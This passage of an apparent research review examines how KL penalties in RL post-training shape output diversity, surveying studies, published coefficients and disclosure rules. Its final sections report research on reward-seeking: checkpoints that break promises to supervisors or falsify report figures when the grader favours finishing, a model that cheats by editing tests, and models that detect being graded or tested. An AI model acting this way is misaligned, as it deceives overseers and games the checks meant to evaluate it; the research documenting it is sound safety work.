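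*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with human stories written for the same Reddit prompts and found the models' plots consistently more alike. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests and warned that switching between models may not restore variety. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), hypotheses that models proposed from the same materials science paper had an average similarity of 0.72 within a model and 0.64 between models from different developers.

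It is less clear whether assistants are becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between different developers' responses fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models had moved toward the common answers over successive releases, while some of the latest Claude models had moved away. Once he separated small models from large ones, he found no significant trend across developers.

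### Base models against their assistants

A survey can provide more evidence about training when it includes the base model. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four assistants built on it. Three were checkpoints from the open Tülu 3 recipe, taken after SFT, after DPO and after the final RL stage. The fourth was Meta's Instruct model.

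When asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the assistants strongly favored 7. The base models also gave 7 most often, but their answers were spread much more evenly. West and Potts then had the models play games against an opponent that could see their probabilities. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the opponent searched the place the model was most likely to choose. A perfectly random player would win about 86 percent of rounds.

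| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Hide-and-seek rounds won | Rock-paper-scissors rounds lost |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 75.5% | 49.4% |
| Tülu after SFT | 53.1% | 47.7% |
| Tülu after DPO | 34.9% | 55.2% |
| Tülu after RL | 33.2% | 55.9% |
| Meta's Instruct | 31.0% | 67.1% |

The RL stage of the Tülu recipe hardly changed either result, because the model had already become predictable during SFT and DPO. Meta's Instruct model was the easiest to beat at both games. West and Potts describe its recipe as SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, which selects the best of several responses for further training. Blaming its predictability on a weak penalty in RL would repeat janus's mistake with text-davinci-002, although DPO does have its own penalty coefficient, β.

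West and Potts also held small poetry contests with human judges. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests and never the most pleasant one. The judges' overall preferences had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. A reward model trained on such preferences would probably favor pleasant poems over original ones, and a weak regularization penalty would let that preference influence the trained model more.

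### Counting only good outputs

Some of the variety that training removes comes from bad outputs, and users lose nothing when it goes. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures "effective semantic diversity", which counts only variety among outputs of adequate quality.

One study gave Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, along with assistants built on them, 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned the same results, even if their code differed. By this measure, models trained with DPO or RL were more diverse than both SFT and base models.

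But among valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. Both results can hold at once. Suppose an SFT model writes 12 valid programs out of 32, and 9 of them do different things, while a preference-tuned model writes 28 valid programs, and 14 of them do different things. The preference-tuned model produces more distinct valid programs, but only 50 percent of its valid programs are distinct, compared with 75 percent for the SFT model. So removing bad outputs explains only part of the narrowing, as Karouzos and colleagues also found along the Olmo 3 pipeline.

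The programming score is flawed because it treats a valid program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote 16 identical working programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52 out of 1, while a model that wrote 32 identical working programs would score zero. The comparison among valid programs avoids this problem, and so does the creative writing score, which was also higher for preference-tuned models.

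However, the writing score depends on a language model's judgment of quality. If that judge has the same preferences as the people in the poetry contests, it may give original stories lower scores and so understate the variety of the models that write them.

Adjusting for quality adds another unknown to an estimate of β. An assistant's effective diversity can rise because it learned in training to write working programs, even if a weak penalty also made those programs more alike.

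### Why different developers' assistants resemble each other

If several developers all used weak regularization penalties, each assistant might repeat itself, but the assistants would not necessarily resemble one another. For example, one could always compare time to a river and another to a thief. Similarity between different developers' assistants needs a common cause, and a weak penalty could increase or decrease that similarity depending on what the developers share.

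Suppose two developers each train a model to choose between the river and the thief, and both models reach the training optimum. In the first two rows of the table, the reference policies differ, but both rewards are 1 higher for the river. In the last two rows, the reference policies are the same, but one reward is 1 higher for the river and the other is 1 higher for the thief.

| Reference probabilities of "river" | Rewards | β | Trained probabilities of "river" |
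|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | Same | 5 | 0.74 and 0.34 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | Same | 0.2 | 0.997 and 0.985 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | Opposite | 5 | 0.83 and 0.77 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | Opposite | 0.2 | 0.998 and 0.026 |

Weakening the regularization penalty makes two assistants almost identical if they share a reward, but makes them less alike if they share a reference model and have opposite rewards. Two assistants that resemble each other could therefore have had weak penalties and similar rewards, or strong penalties and similar reference models.

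There is good evidence that starting points are similar. Most developers train on much of the same web text, and *TokenPrint* (2026) finds that this alone can make models' outputs more alike. Models from different organizations that trained on the Pile, a public text collection, had more similar outputs than expected, even when their tokenizers or network types differed.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found shared habits in base models. Llama 3.1 8B gave varied answers when asked to complete a metaphor about time, but when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87 percent of its metaphors used a river. With the same opening, 85 percent of Olmo 3's metaphors and 76 percent of Qwen3's used a thief. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT mostly reveals preferences from pretraining. Some of the apparent loss of diversity at SFT may therefore come from the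 model adopting an assistant's voice, which narrows its answers to ones it already favored.

One experiment tested whether SFT could create a new preference. It added a single metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, and similar food metaphors for four other topics, to a set of about 1,000 training examples. None of the food metaphors became a preference, but the model learned an implausible metaphor for time after training on five to seven copies of it. Commercial SFT uses far more data, so it could introduce habits that this experiment did not.

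Distillation from a shared teacher model is another likely cause, since a student model can inherit the answers its teacher gives most often. Web pages now contain a lot of text written by assistants, so a base model can learn to imitate it during pretraining. Patel and colleagues say they cannot rule out distillation or shared data as causes of the convergence they measured.

Models from different developers share some habits that simple copying does not explain. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* sampled 20,000 stories from models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and found that 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words, including names, places and professions. Only about 4 percent of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contained one. The paper speculates that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which could push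 them toward the same safe material.

Similar raters and reward models could also make different developers' assistants respond alike. If each developer's raters prefer pleasant poems, separately trained reward models will favor the same style. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per response and found that reward models agreed less with people when the responses were of similar quality. If several developers' reward models underrate the same good response, and the KL penalty coefficient β is small, their assistants could all nearly stop giving it.

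### Separating the possible causes

Controlled training could separate these causes. A research team could pretrain two base models on text from different sources, fine-tune each separately on responses from two teachers, and then train the four resulting models with every combination of two reward models and two values of β. The reward models would be trained on judgments from two groups of raters with different tastes. This requires two pretraining runs, four SFT runs and 16 RL runs, plus repeats to measure chance variation.

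The team would then compare pairs of finished models that share some but not all of these ingredients. If models with the same teacher are alike despite different pretraining text, the teacher is a cause. If models that share only a reward model become more alike as β falls, the reward and the weak penalty jointly contribute to the similarity. The team should also run the same tests on base models with an assistant-style prompt, so that a change of voice is not mistaken for a loss of variety.

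*When Agents Look the Same* (2026) applies the part of this design that deals with teachers, but to how models use software tools rather than how they write. It fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at work, then measured the model's similarity to both Claude and DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the training. One of the similarity measures correctly indicated Claude as the teacher. Without a comparison like this, a general improvement at the task could look like imitation of Claude.

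### From a survey to the penalty

A survey can rank assistants by how varied their responses are under its test conditions, and repeating the survey can detect a change. Neither result gives an estimate of β, because the rankings also reflect how companies serve their models. Parikh scored each model by how unexpected its answers were given all the other models' answers, in bits, where each extra bit means the answers were half as likely. The 25 models in which he could switch off reasoning averaged 2.10 bits without it and 1.54 with the default settings. That difference, between runs of the same weights, is about as large as the gap between Claude Fable 5 (1.76) and Claude Sonnet 5 (1.19).

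An assistant can also give unusual answers without giving varied ones. When Parikh asked for a cheese, most models said cheddar, but Fable 5 named gouda all eight times. An observer who took unusual answers as a sign of a strong penalty could be looking at an assistant that had collapsed onto an unusual favorite.

DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same pretrained base, but V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, and V3.2 did so in only 7. Because the models share a base, something in DeepSeek's later training must have contributed to the difference. But V3.2 had both continued training and a new RL recipe, and the survey cannot show how much either mattered or whether DeepSeek had changed the penalty.

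Parikh also ran his prompts on Olmo 3 7B, whose training recipe is public. Its score fell from 5.82 bits for the base model to 3.74 after SFT and 3.36 after DPO. RL, which used no KL penalty (β = 0), lowered it only to 3.26. The base model's score is inflated because it often failed to answer the question, but the later scores are not. Someone who guessed from the finished model alone that β was zero would have been right, even though almost all of the narrowing happened before RL began.

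## What developers disclose, and how far low diversity should move a belief

Olmo 3's developer published its training recipe, so anyone who guessed from the model's outputs that its β was zero could check. A few other developers have published their KL settings, so readers can also check guesses about the penalty in those models.

### Published KL settings

The first three coefficients below come from papers by OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The GLM-5 entry comes from *GLM-5* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Lambert describes the recipe for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

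| Model | KL coefficient β | Detail that affects what it means |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 0.02 | OpenAI also mixed pretraining text into the RL stage |
| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | 0.01 for the two smaller sizes, 0.005 for the two larger | Meta rescaled the rewards to balance them against the penalty |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 0.001 | For R1-Zero, a sibling model trained without SFT, DeepSeek replaced the reference policy every 400 steps |
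| GLM-5 (2026) | No penalty in reasoning RL | The last training stage imitates earlier checkpoints |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | No penalty and no reference policy | The final model imitates nine RL-trained teachers |

The coefficient fell by a factor of 20 in three years and then disappeared. Five models are a small sample, and developers who publish their settings may differ from those who don't. But the trend has a plausible cause. Developers now do more of their RL with checkable rewards, which Lambert notes are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models.

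Even the nonzero values of β are weak evidence of where training ended. If rewards were normally distributed with a variance of 1, the optimal policy at Llama 2's β of 0.01 would have an average reward 100 standard deviations above the reference policy's. No real response scores that well, so something other than the penalty, such as the length of training or the limits of the reward model, probably determined how far the model moved.

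### Reading a published β

The β = 2 listed in *GLM-5* is a threshold for discarding tokens, though it could be mistaken for the coefficient of a very strong KL penalty. Zhipu generates responses with one piece of software and trains with another, and the two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Training ignores any token for which one probability is more than twice the other.

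The recipe also lists clipping thresholds of 0.2 and 0.28, but Zhipu describes the training as entirely on-policy. If that means one update per batch, neither threshold applies.

Default settings are no safer a guide to the β used in a particular run. Lambert points out that open-instruct, the Allen Institute's training code, sets β to 0.05 by default, but the OLMo-2 run whose logs he shows used the same code with β set to zero.

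A developer may also limit the KL penalty on any one response. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyzes code that caps the log-ratio between the trained and reference policies' probabilities. The cap reduces noise but changes the objective, and more samples don't remove the difference. Suppose the trained policy always gives a response that had a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. The log-ratio is 13.8, so at β = 0.1 the penalty without a cap is 1.38. A cap of 5 reduces it to 0.5.

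"No reference policy" needs similar care. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies a loss that it labels "Kimi", which is built on the quantity

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} - r(x,y) + b(x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the current round, and $b$ is a baseline calculated from a group of sampled responses. If training brings this quantity to zero for every response, the round multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta(r-b)}$. The resulting policy is the optimum of ordinary penalized RL with β = 1/η and $\pi_t$ as the reference.

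With η at 0.1, each round has an effective β of 10, which strongly limits how far the policy can move in that round. But the limit is relative to the policy from the previous round, so the changes accumulate. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better one reaches a probability of 90 percent after 22 rounds and 99.995 percent after 100. A developer could truthfully say that such a recipe has no fixed reference policy, or that it regularizes every update heavily.

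### Explaining diversity when there was no penalty

The strength of regularization is already known for Kimi K3 and for GLM-5's reasoning stage, so low or high diversity in these models' outputs needs another explanation. The same is true of the three Olmo 3 lineages, which kept between 34 and 93 percent of their base model's diversity with β at zero throughout.

A software routine was one cause of lost entropy at Zhipu. GLM-5 saves computation by attending only to the 2,048 most relevant earlier positions in a text. Some fast routines for selecting those positions can return different selections for the same input. When Zhipu used these routines in RL, performance fell drastically within a few steps and entropy dropped sharply. Switching to a slower routine that always returns the same selection fixed the problem. Neither the failed runs nor the successful ones used a KL penalty, so an observer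 who had sampled only a failed run could have wrongly blamed the low entropy on the missing penalty.

Zhipu also tried to keep the model's style from narrowing. In a later RL stage covering writing and conversation, it used human experts' responses as examples, because it had found that optimizing on model-written text alone led to verbose, formulaic prose. *GLM-5* doesn't report how much this changed output diversity.

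The final stage brings a KL divergence back in another form. GLM-5 had gone through several rounds of RL, and each could damage skills from the one before. Zhipu therefore had the model write responses to prompts from earlier stages and replaced the reward for each token with

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_\theta},$$

where the teacher is the checkpoint from the end of that stage. The average of this reward over the model's own responses is minus its KL divergence from the teacher. The stage therefore has no objective except closeness to earlier checkpoints. GLM-5 is thus a model with no KL penalty in its reasoning RL and a final stage that consists of almost nothing else.

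Kimi K3's last stage is similar. Moonshot's abstract for *Kimi K3* (2026) describes RL on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. According to arxiviq's summary of the full report, *Kimi K3*, there were three effort levels for each of the three domains, which accounts for the nine teachers, and the student learned each task from the teacher for that task's domain and effort level. A request for a poem at a given effort level therefore probably draws mostly on what the student learned from one general-purpose teacher.

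### What closed developers disclose, and to whom

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report withheld the training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's system cards, which document a model's safety and abilities, describe some effects of RL. For example, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled RL episodes, including some in which it wrote nothing about grading. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model internally distinguished training environments that were easier to cheat in from harder ones, and did so more as training went on. These findings are more useful than a coefficient for judging what RL did to a model, but they don't show how strongly anything kept the model near its starting point.

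The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising such models. Under Annex XI, the documentation must cover training methods, key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". That wording plainly covers the reward. The Act doesn't mention KL penalties, so a provider could dispute whether β, the penalty's coefficient, counts as a key design choice.

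The public has no right to read this documentation. Companies that build products on a model receive a different set of documents, listed in Annex XII. That list covers matters such as integration and training data but has no entry for what the model optimizes. The Act also requires a public summary, but only of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to produce either set of documents unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

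### How far to update

Outsiders without the recipe have to weigh the evidence from outputs. How much a collapsed-looking model should change their minds depends on how often such models appear with a weak penalty and how often they appear without one. Suppose that 90 percent of weakly penalized models look collapsed, and so do 80 percent of all others. An observer who thought a weak penalty was as likely as not should then move from 50 percent to

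$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.53.$$

Nobody has measured these rates, so the figures are only illustrative. The table varies them, always starting from 50 percent.

| Weakly penalized models that look collapsed | Other models that look collapsed | Probability of a weak penalty if the model looks collapsed | If it looks varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
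| 90% | 45% | 67% | 15% |
| 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 47% | 67% |

The first row seems closer to the truth than the second or third, because most assistants surveyed repeat themselves, and SFT and DPO cause much of the loss of diversity in the open pipelines. The last row matches the direction of Kirk and colleagues' sweep, in which stronger penalties went with less diversity, though it may look backwards.

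In the first row, varied output is much better evidence than collapsed output, because variety is half as common among weakly penalized models as among the others. However, entropy bonuses and broad SFT data can also produce variety.

An observer's prior belief affects the conclusion more than seeing low diversity does. With the rates in the first row, an observer who started at 20 percent would end at 22, and one who started at 90 would end at 91. An observer of a new agentic model might start at 90.

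Extreme collapse might be stronger evidence of a weak penalty than merely looking collapsed. Suppose weakly penalized models and others were equally common, and 5 percent of the former and 1 percent of the latter fell below some very low diversity score. A model below that score would then have an 83 percent chance of having had a weak penalty. But few models would score that low, and the failed GLM-5 runs show that extreme cases can have causes unrelated to the penalty.

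### A test of the inference

Researchers could measure these rates by trying to predict the settings of models whose recipes they already know. None of the training experiments or surveys described so far tested whether a rule learned on some models can predict the penalty used to train others.

Such a test would need many models, including:

- released models with published recipes;
- new runs that vary β while the reward and the reference policy stay fixed;
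- new runs that keep β fixed while the SFT data, the entropy bonus or the length of training varies;
- models trained only with SFT or DPO, so that the predictor can answer that there was no RL penalty. On text-davinci-002, that would have been the right answer.

For every model, the researchers would measure token entropy, variety of wording and meaning, and calibration, using the same prompts and temperatures. They would fit a predictor on some model families and test it on the others. Splitting the models at random would be too easy a test, because a predictor could score well by identifying Qwen models from their style and predicting the β their developers tend to use.

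The predictor should estimate the probability that training used any KL penalty and, if it did, the size of β relative to the spread of the rewards. It should also estimate the KL distance, which may be easier to predict. The researchers should report how well calibrated the probabilities are and by what factor the estimates of β are typically wrong.

They also need a baseline. The nonzero coefficients in the recipes above, along with open-instruct's default, run from 0.001 to 0.05. Guessing 0.007 every time, without looking at any outputs, would be within a factor of about seven of all of them, so a predictor accurate to within a factor of ten would be no improvement. A second baseline should use only the release date and type of model, since the penalty has become rarer over time.

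The main obstacle is the small number of models. Researchers would need about 200 independent models in each group to distinguish a collapse rate of 90 percent from one of 80 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level and with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Checkpoints from one run, or several models distilled from the same teacher, wouldn't count as independent. Researchers could train enough small models, but the results might not apply to the largest assistants.

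### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Someone who worries about weak regularization may really want to know whether RL taught a model to pursue its reward at the expense of what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this more directly. The team, from the safety organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. (The grader is whatever process scores its outputs.)

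Ordinary outputs can't reveal this. When the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developer, so every measure of entropy and diversity would be the same too. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use the first style, then

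$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

and a positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to set the two preferences against each other. When they described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it.

The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model grew during the run, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

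A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | When the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it predicted the grader would favor. A separate test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, gave a similar result.

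This is far better evidence of what RL did than low entropy, because it compares checkpoints of one model and manipulates the suspected cause. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models with known aims. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained a further version with RL on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. That version shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

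The o3 result for this method comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. The team needed many attempts to make the invented documents work, so a null result on a new model could mean only that the documents failed. The method also requires fine-tuning, which outsiders can do on open-weight models but not on the o3 checkpoints. Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants is less reliable, because the model may recognize the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code that users preferred.

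The method also doesn't measure regularization. Højmark and colleagues don't give a KL coefficient for the o3 run, and they compared earlier and later checkpoints rather than runs with different penalties. To find out whether a penalty slows the growth of reward-seeking, someone would have to repeat the run with several KL coefficients.

### What a known β leaves open

Even if a developer published the coefficient β and the scale of the reward, an outsider couldn't tell from them which way the model had changed, because the reward itself determines the direction in which the log-odds between two responses shift. β affects how far they shift.

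This matters to anyone trying to learn whether training made a model more or less willing to accept correction, such as an instruction to stop what it is doing. The table shows the results of four possible training runs. The first two start from a reference policy that complies half the time, and the last two from one that complies 10 percent of the time.

| Reference policy complies | Reward is 1 higher for | β | Trained policy complies |
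|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Complying | 0.455 | 90% |
| 50% | Carrying on | 0.455 | 10% |
| 10% | Complying | 10 | 11% |
| 10% | Complying | 0.228 | 90% |

The first two runs have the same β, entropy and KL distance but produce opposite behavior. In the third, a strong penalty preserves the reference policy's resistance to correction, and in the fourth, a weak penalty lets training remove it. A weak penalty is therefore a reason for concern only if the reward favored the wrong behavior.

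To learn the direction, an observer must know what the reward favored or test how the model responds to correction. Even a direct test could mislead. For example, the late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed its grader rewarded honesty, but 13 percent of the time when it believed the opposite.
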